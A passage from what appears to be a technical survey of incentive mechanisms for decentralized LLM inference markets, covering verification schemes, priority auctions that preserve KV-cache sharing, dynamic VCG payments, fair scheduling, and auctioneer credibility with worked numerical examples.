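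6p − 10(1 − p) > −2

which means p must exceed one half. If most checkers in the network are honest, a provider that did the work will probably win, and one that cheated will probably lose.

Checkers may also skip the work, because if nearly all answers are honest, a checker that approves everything without looking is nearly always right. VeriLLM addresses this with peer prediction, which rewards reports that match other people's when nobody can observe the truth directly. A simple verdict of "correct" would be easy to match, so checkers also have to match the sampled numbers, which they have almost no chance of guessing. In the example, checkers that agree with the majority gain 6 and the others lose 2. A checker acting alone therefore can't profit from skipping the work, but several checkers could still do the computation once and share the results privately.

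### Scoring answers instead of checking the computation

Under a scheme called Proof of Quality, nobody checks which model ran. Other machines score the answer instead. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference*, extend the scheme to take account of costs. All of them work for DGrid AI, a company building a network of this kind. A provider's reward is

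reward = α × quality − β × cost

Quality is the average score from up to three small models, and cost is the provider's typical delay. Both range from 0 to 1, and the weights α and β set the balance between them. Scorers receive a reward of the same form that uses how close their score is to the average instead of quality.

The tests used five models with 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters and 400 prompts, half of them questions about a passage and half news articles to summarise. Over 5,000 simulated rounds, the two models with the best answers, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, earned 0.62 and 0.60 on average. The two with the worst answers earned 0.13 and 0.16. The best models were also the fastest, so the results are little help in judging how the rule trades quality against speed.

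The scorers' results are more worrying. The table compares their average rewards with the correlation between their scores and a measure of how well each answer matched the reference answer.

| Scorer | Correlation with measured quality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| MiniLM | −0.24 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa | −0.04 | 0.54 |

MiniLM tended to give worse answers higher scores, but it earned almost as much as the best scorer because it was fast and its scores were close enough to the average. DeBERTa was about six times slower, which largely explains its lower reward. Tian and colleagues take MiniLM's high reward as a sign that the mechanism rewards diversity among scorers, but the formula penalises disagreement.

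The scorers could also compare each answer with a reference answer, which they would not have in a real market. None of the simulated providers cheated, and the researchers measured everyone's delay themselves. If providers had to report their own costs, this formula would pay them more for reporting lower costs.

### Future business as the penalty

A client with many requests can punish a bad provider by taking its business elsewhere. Cao and colleagues use this threat in a mechanism that needs no access to the provider's machines. One client has T requests and several providers to choose from, each of which can cheat on the model it runs and the token count it reports. After each request, the client pays the bill, judges what the answer was worth and decides where to send the next request. In this setup, a provider counts as honest if it spends its full price on the work, so any profit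 comes from cheating.

Suppose the client would gain 6 per request from an honest A and 5 from an honest B. The client first tests both, then tells A to match B's 5. A gets most of the remaining requests as long as the client's average gain stays close to 5, and loses them if the average falls too low. A therefore does best to leave the client with 5 and keep the other 1. "Second-best" in the paper's title means that the client gains only as much as it would from an honest runner-up, even though the best provider does the work.

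A can take the extra 1 by using a cheaper model or by padding the bill. Cao and colleagues assume that spending more on an answer always adds at least as much value as it costs. The client's gain is fixed at 5, so A keeps the rest of the value after its costs. Under this assumption, that amount is largest when A runs its best model, so A would rather pad the bill than use a cheaper model.

The threat weakens near the end, when a provider has no future business to protect. The mechanism therefore ends with a "blind trust" period, in which the client sends out some requests and pays for whatever length the providers bill, up to a maximum. Providers will spend as little as possible on these requests and bill the maximum, so the period works as a bonus. Provider A gets part of its bonus only if it has kept to the required standard. Each provider also gets more of these requests if it gave better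 answers and sent smaller bills in the initial tests, which gives it a reason to be honest in those tests.

Following this plan is approximately a dominant strategy. With high probability, no other strategy would earn a provider more than about T<sup>1−ε</sup> log T extra over the whole run, where the designer picks ε between 0 and ½. The client's total gain falls short of the second-best level by at most about

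T<sup>1−ε</sup> log T + T<sup>2ε</sup>

Per request, both amounts shrink slowly towards zero as T grows. With a million requests and ε = 0.3, the first term is about 219,000, ignoring constant factors, or about 0.22 per request. A perfect answer is worth 1 in the paper's experiments.

Cao and colleagues also prove that no mechanism with this kind of approximate guarantee can ensure that the client gets any fixed share of the difference between 5 and 6. To make A give up part of its advantage, the client would have to offer A more future business than the client has.

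The mechanism was tested in a simulation with a million requests and three providers, each of which could secretly switch among three models. The strongest provider's models included GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The requests were network-flow problems, which a program can grade, and the simulation drew on 2,000 recorded results per model. Each provider could follow any of six strategies, from complete honesty to always using its worst model and billing the maximum.

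On average across its rivals' strategies, the strongest provider earned the most by following the recommended plan, and it received about 874,000 of the requests. Because this provider cheated within the permitted limits, the client gained about 611,000 from it, roughly a quarter less than the 808,000 it gained when the provider was completely honest.

The mechanism doesn't require inspecting machines, but the client still has to judge the value of every answer and keep its word. By the time the blind trust period begins, the client has received nearly all its useful answers and would save money by leaving. Cao and colleagues assume it stays. A provider that expects the client to leave has much less reason to behave well in the earlier phases.

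## How do queues and shared caches change the incentives?

When more requests arrive than a provider can start, some have to wait, and only the clients know how much the delay harms them. If priority is free, every client calls its request urgent, since the claim can only help. The provider then learns nothing from these claims and might as well serve the queue in random order.

Charging for priority makes it expensive to exaggerate. As Harris and colleagues note, most large model companies sell priority in two or three tiers at fixed prices, so clients with very different needs end up in the same tier. An auction lets each client choose how much to bid. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) lists a 1967 paper by Kleinrock among the first on such auctions. In Kleinrock's paper, each customer moves ahead of everyone who has bid less.

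In LLM inference, the KV cache makes the queue faster when requests with the same opening text follow one another. Ordering requests by bids alone can separate them and slow the queue.

### An auction that keeps shared prompts together

Harris and colleagues' auction for one model on one machine keeps such requests together. Each bid states what the client would pay to move a request from last place in a batch to first. The value falls evenly from first place to last, so a request worth 6 in first place is worth 4 with two thirds of the other requests behind it, and nothing in last place. Welfare is the sum of these values.

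The provider arranges the prompts in a prefix tree, where prompts that open with the same text share a branch until their text differs. Once the provider starts on a branch, it has to finish every request there before moving to another, so the shared text can stay in the cache until all of them have used it. Bids affect only which branch the provider takes first at each fork, which is the one with the highest average bid.

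Suppose three requests share a prefix and bid 6, 2 and 1, while an unrelated request bids 4. The group's average bid is 3, so the unrelated request goes first. With four requests, first place gives a request its full value, second place two thirds, third place one third and fourth place nothing. Welfare is therefore 4 + 6 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓ = 8.67.

| Order of bids | Shared prompts stay together | Welfare |
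|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 2, 1 | Yes | 8.67 |
| 6, 2, 1, 4 | Yes | 7.67 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1 | No | 9.33 |

The average bid is the right figure to compare because a branch delays other requests in proportion to its size. If the unrelated request goes first, three requests wait behind its bid of 4, which counts for 3 × 4 = 12. If the group goes first, one request waits behind each of its three bids, which counts for 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. Dividing both totals by three gives the averages, 4 and 3, so comparing the averages gives the same answer.

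Keeping the group together reduces welfare by 0.67 here, and the loss can never exceed half of the best possible welfare. Reversing any order that keeps shared prompts together gives another order that does too. Each request's values in the two orders add up to its full bid, so the welfare of the two orders adds up to the sum of all bids, which is 13 in this example. The better of the two therefore achieves at least half of that sum, and no order can achieve more than the whole sum.

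### What a place in the queue costs

Each client pays the VCG price, which is the loss its bid causes the others. If the unrelated client had bid zero, the group would have gone first and its members would have received a total value of 6 + 2 × ⅔ + 1 × ⅓ = 7.67. They receive 4.67 instead, so the unrelated client pays 3 for a place worth 4. By the same calculation, the client that bid 6 pays 1, the client that bid 2 pays 0.33, and the client that bid 1 pays nothing.

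The client at 6 could bring its group to the front by bidding more than 9, but it would then pay 4 for a place worth 6, so its gain would fall from 3 to 2.

This calculation sets a client's bid to zero but leaves its requests in the queue. The VCG payments described earlier instead compare the outcome with one in which the client is absent. That comparison would fail here because a request at the back makes everyone else's position look better. The other three could have a total of at most 7 without the request at 1, but 8.67 with it. The formula would therefore pay that request's client 1.67 for being in the queue, and anyone could earn money by submitting requests they didn't need. Harris and colleagues avoid this by treating the requests as fixed and considering only how the bids change their order.

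A shared prefix also lets clients benefit from one another's bids. If the client at 6 valued first place at 20 instead, its whole group would go first. The requests at 2 and 1 would overtake the one at 4, and their clients would pay only 0.33 and 0, respectively. Honest bidding is still best for each client, but a request's place now depends partly on which other requests start with the same text.

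That lets clients gain by manipulating their prompts, because the proof of truthfulness covers only bids and takes the prompts as given. Suppose the client at 6 adds a random word to the start of its prompt. Its request no longer belongs to the group, so it goes first, pays 2.33 and gains 3.67 instead of 3. The provider has to process the shared text twice. Losing the usual discount for cached input wouldn't deter the client, since its request was the first of its group and had nothing in the cache to reuse.

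### The auction in tests

Harris and colleagues ran the auction in front of SGLang, a common serving engine that already groups prompts by prefix. They used one Nvidia H100 GPU, a model with 32 billion parameters, a queue of 1,024 requests and a cache that could hold 23,000 tokens. The prompts came from public datasets, but the values were random and all the simulated clients bid honestly.

When requests had independent values, the auction raised welfare by 12 to 18.6% over an order that kept shared prompts together but ignored bids. The gain reached about 100% when only one group of requests had bids above zero. Cache use and the average time to first token hardly changed in either case. But the auction needs a long queue to be useful. On one workload, the gain was 12% when the provider ordered the whole queue at once but only 1% when it ordered 32 requests at a time.

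Ordering by bids alone produced even higher welfare than the auction, which fell 19 to 22% short. But ordering by bids alone often slowed the whole queue.

| Workload | Cache hits, auction | Cache hits, bids alone | Average time to first token under bids alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of coding agents | 75% | 48% | 2.4 times as long |
| Reasoning over long articles | 96% | 20% | 12 times as long |
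| Reasoning over short prompts | 79% | 81% | The same |

On the long articles, clients waited an average of 559 seconds when bids alone set the order and 46 seconds under the auction. The welfare measure doesn't reflect this difference because it counts places in the queue instead of seconds. Most clients would presumably prefer a later place in a faster queue, so the auction's apparent welfare loss on this workload is probably a gain.

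With short prompts, keeping the groups together reduced welfare by 20% and saved no time, because all the shared text fit in the cache at once and would have stayed there in any order. A provider could avoid this loss by applying the grouping rule only when the cache is too small for the waiting requests.

The provider also has to decide how long to collect requests before ordering them. When requests arrived faster than the machine could serve them, raising the batch size from 64 to 512 added only about 10 seconds to the average delay, because the requests would have waited anyway. When the machine could keep up, the same change raised the delay from 45 to 328 seconds.

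Harris and colleagues wrote a bidding program for clients who would run out of budget if they bid honestly in every round. It multiplies every value by the same fraction, which it lowers when spending runs ahead of plan and raises when spending falls behind. If all clients shrink their bids equally, the order stays the same. If only the client at 4 halves its bid, the group goes first and welfare falls from 8.67 to 7.67.

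In simulations over 60 batches, welfare fell by roughly 10% when half of the clients used this program and aimed to spend half of what honest bidding would have cost them.

### When the patient client should go first

Elmachtoub and colleagues study a provider that also decides how long to work on each request. More reasoning improves the answer but delays the requests queued behind it. Clients in their model value a better answer equally and differ only in how much they lose from each minute of delay.

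Suppose the provider plans one minute of work for a patient client, who loses 2 per minute until the answer arrives, and ten minutes for an impatient client, who loses 6 per minute. Serving the patient client first gives a total loss of 1 × 2 + 11 × 6 = 68, while the other order gives 10 × 6 + 11 × 2 = 82. The patient client should go first because its job is so short.

A provider that can't tell the clients apart can offer both options at different prices and let them choose. But the long option delivers its answer ten minutes later, which costs the impatient client 60 and the patient client 20. Any discount or quality improvement that persuades the impatient client to accept the delay will also persuade the patient one. So no prices can produce the cheaper order. In general, a truthful menu can never make impatient clients wait longer than patient ones.

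The conflict arises when most clients are patient. Giving such a large group long jobs would slow the queue, so the provider would ideally give them short jobs and serve them first. If the value of an answer is proportional to the planned work, the best truthful menu achieves at least 75% of the welfare that a provider with full information could reach. In a case study based on coding trials with GPT-5.6 Sol at five levels of reasoning effort, the loss reached 53.4%.

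This result depends on having only two kinds of client. If urgency varies continuously and the provider adapts the work to each level, the best plan gives more urgent clients shorter jobs and earlier places in the queue. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the provider can then implement that plan through a price menu without loss. Coarse tiers may therefore cause part of the problem.

### Winning today's request to hold tomorrow's cache

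With several providers, assigning one request also changes the cost of the next. Suppose a client will send two requests in the same conversation. Provider P can serve a request at a cost of 7 without a cache and 2 with one. Provider Q can serve each request at a cost of 6, but its memory is full, so it can't cache anything.

If each request is assigned in a separate second-price auction and the agents report honestly, Q wins both requests. Q costs less than P for the first, and P still has no cache for the second because it didn't serve the first. The pool spends 12 in total. If P served both requests, the pool would spend 9, with 7 for the first and 2 for the second, which could reuse P's cache.

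Once P holds the cache, it can serve the second request at a cost of 2, while Q's cost is 6. A second-price rule then pays P 6, for a profit of 4. P should therefore want to win the first request even at a loss. If P reports a cost of 5 instead of its true cost of 7, and Q reports honestly, P wins the first request and is paid 6. It loses 1 on that request but earns 4 on the second. The false report leaves P better off by 3 and also lowers the pool's total cost by 3.

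Each auction is truthful on its own, but the proof doesn't account for how winning the first request changes P's cost of serving the second. P's best first report depends on what Q will charge later and on whether the client will come back, so P no longer has one report that is best whatever the others do. If P wins the first request and the client then leaves, P loses 1 and the pool spends 7 on work that Q could have done for 6. P's gamble is profitable on average only if the chance of a second request is above one in four, and perhaps only the client knows that chance.

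The cache also weakens competition for every later request, and clients pay more when the winner's rivals are expensive. At DeepSeek's peak prices, the coding request from the first section cost $0.0037 with a cache and $0.0152 without one. If those prices were the providers' costs, a second-price auction would charge the client $0.0152, and the provider with the cache would keep the whole saving.

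Auctioning the conversation as a unit would solve both problems in this example. P would report a total cost of 9 and Q 12, so P would win with an honest report and receive 12. If Q could also keep a cache and had the same costs as P, the payment would fall to 9, because the providers would compete before either of them had the cache. However, the client would need to know the length of the conversation in advance, and it would have to stay with P even if P became busy.

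A unit of this kind also can't capture the value of one client's cache for another client's requests. When many clients use the same instructions or documents, a provider that wins one request may gain an advantage on thousands of others. The hub in IEMAS uses its prefix ledger to estimate which providers hold which text, but it assigns each batch separately and doesn't account for how useful a cache will be later.

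### VCG payments over many rounds

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG payments to decisions that affect later rounds. Agents report their private information in every round. The hub then chooses the plan with the highest expected welfare from that point on, giving less weight to later rounds. It charges each agent for the loss the current decision imposes on the others, now and in the future.

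Their simplest example is a machine that completes one task per round. Suppose three clients value their tasks at 10, 6 and 4, and each round of delay reduces a task's value by 10%. Without the first client, the other two tasks would be worth a total of 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6. With the first client, both finish a round later and are worth 8.64. The first client pays the difference, 0.96. It would have paid 6 in a second-price auction for a single slot, because it would have shut the others out instead of only delaying them.

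The same principle solves the problem of P and Q. The hub takes into account that P's costs will fall once it has the cache, so it gives P both requests when the reports are honest. Without P, the others would have spent 6 on each request, so P receives 6 each time. It loses 1 on the first request and gains 4 on the second, just as it did by lying.

The client also has a reason to report truthfully whether it will send a second request, because it pays for the work it causes, which is 7 for the first request and 2 for the second. If it falsely promised a second request, the hub would choose P for the first one and the client would pay 7 instead of 6. If it hid the second request, Q would serve both and the client would pay 12 instead of 9.

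| Rule | Who serves | Cost to the pool | Provider receives | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two second-price auctions, honest reports | Q, Q | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Two second-price auctions, P reports 5 at first | P, P | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| One auction for the conversation | P, P | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Dynamic VCG | P, P | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The last row shows a deficit of 3. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that the hub never needs outside money in their setting, where agents compete for something the hub controls. The mechanism can run a deficit when agents on both sides of a trade have private information, as in the case of one buyer and one seller that Yoon (2021) analyses in *Dynamic mechanism design*. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an efficient alternative by Athey and Segal that balances the budget in every round. But according to Bergemann and Välimäki, that mechanism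 needs extra conditions to keep agents from leaving, including that the agents are patient enough.

The guarantee of honesty is also weaker than in a single auction. Reporting honestly is an agent's best choice at every point, whatever the others' current costs and values, but only if the others report honestly too. All agents must also know and agree on the probability of each future cost or value, given the present state and the hub's decision. For example, P and the hub would have to agree on the chance that the client comes back.

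*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) relaxes part of this requirement by letting the seller learn those chances over time. Dynamic VCG also assumes that each agent's value depends only on the outcome and its own information, as *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) points out. This assumption is harder to drop, and it fails for a client whose value depends on the provider's quality.

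The largest obstacle for an inference pool is probably computation. In every round, the hub has to find the best long-run plan, then recompute it with each agent left out in turn. The plan depends on the state of the pool, which includes the contents of every cache. A single provider with room for 15 out of 1,000 conversations has more than 10<sup>32</sup> possible cache contents. A real hub would have to use an approximate plan, and VCG payments may then reward lying, as the greedy matching example showed.

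### Equal shares without payments

A provider can also ignore urgency and give every user an equal share of the machine. The Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which *Equinox* (2025) describes, adds up each user's input and output tokens and serves the users with the lowest totals first. Users gain nothing by calling a request urgent, because the scheduler doesn't take reported urgency into account.

However, an equal split at every moment wastes time. If two agents each need the whole machine for 10 minutes, both finish after 20 minutes when they split it equally, but one could finish after 10 without delaying the other if they took turns. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a scheduler on this idea in *Justitia*. It calculates the order in which agents would finish under an equal split, then gives them priority in that order, so each can use as much of the machine as it needs.

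Justitia needs to know how much work each agent will bring. It measures this by the memory that the KV cache occupies over time. For a prompt of p tokens and an answer of d tokens, the cost is

pd + d²/2

since the prompt stays in memory for all d steps and the answer adds one token at each step. The length of the answer isn't known beforehand, so a small neural network for each type of agent predicts the total cost from the prompt. Justitia assigns an agent its place when it arrives and never has to recalculate it. Yang and colleagues prove that no agent finishes more than a fixed time later than it would have under the ideal equal split.

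In a test on vLLM with 300 agents doing tasks such as summarising documents and checking code, the scheduler reduced average completion time by 57.5% compared with VTC. 92% of agents finished no later than under VTC, and the worst delay among the rest was 26%. Always serving the agent with the least remaining work was about as fast on average, but it could delay a large agent indefinitely if small ones kept arriving.

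These results provide little evidence about agents that misrepresent their work. When Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the true resource use by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%. But random errors move some agents forward in the queue and others back, while an agent that misleads the scheduler on purpose would always move itself forward. Dai, Shahout and Sharif showed in *Jumping the Line* (2026) that the request length a scheduler predicts can be manipulated.

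An agent can also gain by splitting its work. Suppose A needs the machine for 12 minutes and B for 8. B would finish first under an equal split, so Justitia serves B first and A finishes after 20 minutes. If A submits its work as two agents of 6 minutes each, both would finish before B under an equal split, so Justitia serves them first. A then finishes after 12 minutes and B after 20, and the average completion time rises from 14 to 16 minutes. Splitting would be easy for many of these agents because their work already has parallel parts. A provider could prevent it by counting shares per client, as VTC does, but only if it can tell which agents belong to the same client.

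*Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) combines fair shares with the reuse of cached prefixes, and includes tests with a client that sends more requests than the others. A scheduler can detect such a client by counting its requests, but hidden demand is harder to deal with. If each client has a fixed share of the cache, a client that needs a popular document can pretend not to need it, wait for others to store it in their shares, and then use their copy.

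*FairRide* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem for shared files. It makes users who don't contribute space for a file wait on some of their reads, even though the file is already in memory. These delays lose some of the speed gained by sharing, but the cache was still 2.6 times as efficient as separate caches for each user.

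## Who runs the market when no one is in charge?

Most of the mechanisms described so far need a hub. In IEMAS, for example, trusted hubs predict what each answer is worth, solve the matching and set every payment. Nobody owns all the machines in such a pool, but a central auctioneer replaces the central scheduler. The proofs of truthfulness show that agents can't gain by lying to the auctioneer, assuming the auctioneer follows its own rules.

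*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in a market for shared computing capacity must trust the operator to collect every bid without altering it, compute the assignment that the rules prescribe, charge exactly the prescribed payments and keep the bids secret from businesses it has ties with. In a sealed auction an agent can't check any of this, because it sees only its own bid, assignment and payment.

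### How a hub can profit from an invented rival

In the three-provider auction, A, B and C reported costs of 4, 7 and 9, and A should receive 7. Suppose the client pays the hub and the hub pays A. The hub could tell A that a rival reported 4.10, pay A that amount, charge the client 7 and keep 2.90. If it also told the client that the second-lowest report was 8.90, it could charge that amount and keep 4.80. A can't rule out a rival at 4.10, and the client can't know that B reported 7.

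This is possible because A reports honestly. If A expects the hub to invent a rival bid just above its own, A knows that its report will set its payment, so it does best to inflate the report. The second-price auction then becomes a first-price auction, in which the winner is paid its own bid.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) model an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules in any way that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation for what it saw. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any such deviation. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price sales and admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot. They also quote a trade newsletter about online advertising exchanges that raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

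Their main result is that no auction that maximizes the auctioneer's revenue and charges only the winner has all three of the properties in the table. The result assumes that bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution and that this distribution meets a regularity condition.

| Auction | Needs only one round | Honesty is each bidder's best choice | Auctioneer can't gain by cheating |
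|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending price | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner already knows what it owes. Ferreira and Weinberg report in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) that a desire for transparency led major advertising exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions.

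The ascending auction is credible because a cheating auctioneer risks losing the sale. When sellers compete, the price falls instead, and each provider leaves when the price drops below its cost. B leaves at 7, so A wins at that price. Suppose the hub can resell A's answer for 20 and knows only that costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If it stops at 7, it earns 13. If it pretends that B is still bidding and lowers the price to 6, it earns 14 if A stays, but there is a one in seven chance that A leaves and the hub has no provider, so its expected profit falls to 12.

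With a resale price of 10, the hub would cheat. Stopping at 7 earns it 3, while going down to 5 earns it 5 with a probability of five in seven, or 3.57 on average. Akbarpour and Li's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only auctions that already maximize the auctioneer's income. For a hub whose income is its margin, the credible auction may therefore be inefficient. A hub that maximized its income would announce beforehand that it never pays more than 5. It would then have no reason to cheat, but the pool would lose every worthwhile trade in which the cheapest provider's cost is between 5 and 10.

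Many rounds also take time. Lowering the price from 10 to 7 in steps of 0.1 takes 30 rounds. At 50 milliseconds per round, that adds 1.5 seconds to a request whose answer might otherwise begin within half a second. Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions must finish in milliseconds, which rules out multi-round designs.

The first-price auction loses its credibility if the seller has private information about its own cost. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that such a seller can profit by adjusting its behaviour to what it learns during the auction, while the auction still looks like an ordinary sealed one to every bidder. The bidders don't know the seller's cost, so they can't tell which minimum price an honest seller would have set. A hub that also runs its own machines would have this kind of private information.

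How much a hub could gain by cheating depends on the market. In simulated markets with scarce capacity, Lovén and colleagues found that inventing bidders raised the operator's revenue by 0.9 to 2.2% of total welfare, while altering a real bidder's report raised it by at most 0.02%. Neither manipulation directly reduced welfare, but they warn that agents facing a cheating operator lose their reason to bid truthfully, and the assignment then gets worse.

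### Can agents do the hub's calculations themselves?

The agents would not have to trust the hub as much if they did its work themselves. *Algorithmic mechanism design*, the study of mechanisms as computing problems, usually assumes a trusted centre. *Distributed algorithmic mechanism design*, a chapter by Feigenbaum, Schapira and Shenker, covers problems that have no such centre. Parkes and Shneidman (2004) write in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that Feigenbaum and colleagues started this field but focused on the amount of computation and communication, and paid less attention to whether agents would choose to run the algorithm they were given.

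Agents that calculate the payments themselves may well not do so honestly. In the earlier matching example, client A got a slot at S2 and paid 3. Its request cost 1, and the other 2 was the difference between the 9 that the other clients could have had without A and the 7 that they had with it. If A calculates what the others could have had, it can announce 7 instead of 9 and pay only 1. VCG payments are truthful because an agent can't influence that number, which is no longer the case when the agents do the calculation.

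Parkes and Shneidman therefore require an agent to report its own values truthfully, forward other agents' messages unchanged and carry out its share of the computation correctly. They propose several ways to make all three worthwhile for the agent.

One way to keep agents honest when they run the market's calculations is to divide the work among them. An agent can help search for the best overall assignment, since its own gain rises with total welfare, but it must not influence the calculation that leaves it out. Another way is redundancy. The centre gives each piece of work to two agents, repeats the calculation itself if their answers differ, and punishes whoever was wrong. A batch of 16 requests in IEMAS requires 17 matching problems, so with redundancy the agents would solve 34 instead of the hub solving 17.

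Under a simpler payment rule, the centre pays each client the net value that the others receive and charges nothing for displacing them. No client then has a reason to sabotage any calculation, but in this example the centre would have to pay 7 to A, 5 to B and 12 to C, a total of 24, in a market that creates only 12 in value.

Under these schemes, following the instructions is each agent's best choice whatever the others' private values are, provided that the others follow them too. The schemes still have a centre, which receives every report over a trusted channel, picks the best of the proposed assignments and enforces the result. Parkes and Shneidman also point out that one of their own assumptions is awkward. There is a reason to spread computation among the agents only if it uses significant resources, yet they assume that an agent will do it without being paid, as if it used none.

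### Commitments, ledgers and trusted chips

The hub can instead keep doing the calculations and let the agents check them. In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, each bidder first sends a commitment, a scrambled version of its bid that hides the number but prevents the bidder from changing it later. The auctioneer forwards every commitment to all the bidders. In a second round, the bidders reveal their bids, the auctioneer forwards those too, and everyone can check the result.

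A dishonest auctioneer can still commit to invented bids and reveal only the useful ones. In the three-provider auction, the hub could commit to bids of 2, 3 and 4.50 under false names. After A revealed its bid of 4, the hub would reveal only the 4.50, and A's payment would fall from 7 to 4.50. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who commits to a bid but doesn't reveal it, and they give the fine to the winner. A fine above 1.25 per hidden bid would make the trick unprofitable, because the hub gains 2.50 and hides two bids.

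The auctioneer chooses its fake bids before it knows the real ones, so the fine has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that such a fine exists if very high values are rare enough. For some distributions with many extreme values, no fine is large enough, even with a single bidder.

The scheme also needs a channel that the hub can't tamper with, so that bidders can be sure they all see the same commitments. A public ledger such as a blockchain works because many machines keep the record jointly and no single operator can alter it. According to Lovén and colleagues, later work showed that any public broadcast channel is enough. The scheme extends to some markets with several items, including ones where each agent wants one of a fixed number of identical slots, but it fails under more complicated capacity limits.

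Both the delay and the loss of privacy matter for inference. The ledger has to record the commitments before anyone reveals a bid, so each auction waits for two entries. If an entry takes a second, the auction lasts longer than many answers take to begin. The pool could auction capacity by the hour instead of by the request, but the reports would then not reflect changes in load and cache contents. The scheme also reveals every provider's cost to its rivals. This is commercially awkward, and some guarantees assume that providers don't know their rivals' costs, including the one Rontogiannis and colleagues give for providers still learning their own costs.

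Trusted hardware could protect privacy better. The hub would run the published auction program in a protected part of a chip, which would hide the bids and certify that this program produced the result, without an extra bidding round. But the chip can verify only the calculation. It can't distinguish a real provider's bid from one the hub invented, or detect bids the hub discarded before they reached the chip. Ferreira and Weinberg regard invented bidders as unavoidable online, so they reject protocols that rely on most participants being honest.

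A ledger could also let anyone compete to be the hub. *Markets for Decentralized Computation*, Durvasula's theoretical post for the company Ritual, describes rival market-makers who propose complete assignments with prices. Clients and providers can accept or refuse these proposals. In the post's example, one request is worth 6 and needs two machines that cost 1 each. A lone market-maker with perfect information charges 6, pays out 2 and keeps the whole gain of 4.

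If the rule is to choose the proposal with the smallest margin, a market-maker can win by proposing to serve nobody at a margin of zero. Durvasula therefore looks for a better test that compares the prices rival proposals offer to the same clients and providers. The test is meant to reach the most valuable assignment without a subsidy or a margin. The analysis assumes that market-makers already know everyone's values and costs, which the other mechanisms pay agents to reveal.

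Removing the hub operator's motive to cheat may be easier than checking its work. If payments pass straight from clients to providers and the operator earns nothing from them, it doesn't profit from inventing a rival. Lovén and colleagues prove that this separation restores credibility under several further conditions, including that the operator owns no stake, however small, in a business that receives the payments. The separation doesn't stop a provider from hiding capacity to raise prices, as provider A did earlier by offering one slot instead of two.

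### Selling half-finished work

Agents can also trade directly with one another. In the markets of Gemp and colleagues, each agent auctions its unfinished work to the next, and whoever finishes the task collects the client's reward. No one has to work out how much each step contributed, because each earlier agent earns what the next one pays.

Suppose a client pays 10 for a correct answer. Agent G gathers evidence at a cost of 1. Agents X and Y can each turn the evidence into an answer, X at a cost of 2 and Y at a cost of 3, so the evidence is worth 8 to X and 7 to Y. G receives part of the client's 10 through the price of the evidence. Any agents that had worked on the task before G would also receive part of it, through the prices that G and its rivals paid. Gemp and colleagues compare three rules for these sales.

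| Rule | X pays | G receives | Platform adds | If X is the only buyer | Is an honest bid best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | About 7 | About 7 | 0 | X pays almost nothing, and so G receives almost nothing | No |
| Second-price | 7 | 8 | 1 | X pays 0, G receives 8 and the platform adds 8 | Yes, for a buyer that considers only this trade |
| Credit-conserving | 7 | 7 | 0 | X pays 0 and G receives 0 | Yes, for a buyer that considers only this trade |

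Under the second-price rule, the seller receives the winner's full bid, so G can bid up to 8 − 1 = 7 for the original question, which is all the welfare the pool can produce from it. The other two rules pass back about 1 less. If gathering the evidence cost 7.50, the work would still create 0.50 of welfare, but G would refuse to do it for 7.

The exact signal depends on the platform's subsidy, which has no upper limit. A buyer colluding with the seller could bid 100, still pay 7, and leave the platform to cover the other 93.

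If X had an identical rival, both would bid 8. The buyer would pay 8 and the seller would receive 8, so the full value would pass back without a subsidy. Chang and colleagues assumed such clones in their earlier theory for this reason. Gemp and colleagues object that the winner would make no profit, so a real firm would have no reason to take part, let alone copy its own agent. The market therefore needs rivals that are close but not identical.

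A single buyer causes the opposite problem, as the table shows. G receives nothing for evidence that cost it 1, and soon stops gathering it. Gemp and colleagues saw this problem spread through a simulated translation market in which agents earned $1 for getting a text into the right language. With one agent for each pair of languages, the first-price and credit-conserving markets collapsed. Unpaid agents went bankrupt, their exit left other sellers with only one buyer, and those sellers then failed too. The second-price market needed subsidies of up to $0.88 for a single sale.

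With two slightly different agents per language pair, the first-price market recovered under only two of the four bidding programs tested. One of the other two sampled its bids around its estimate of the lowest winning bid, so it lost half its auctions even when the estimate was right. With four agents per pair, all four programs worked.

### How well the resale markets performed

Gemp and colleagues then used the first-price rule with language models. In News Market, eight agents, two per collection, searched four separate collections of invented documents, and a sales agent wrote the final answer. In HotpotQA, ten agents each held one paragraph, and three others competed to answer. The baseline was ReAct, in which a single model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. The market agents all used Gemini-3.5-flash-lite. Costs are in US cents per task.

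| Method | News Market success | News Market cost | HotpotQA success | HotpotQA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, best bidding program | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| One controller, same small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
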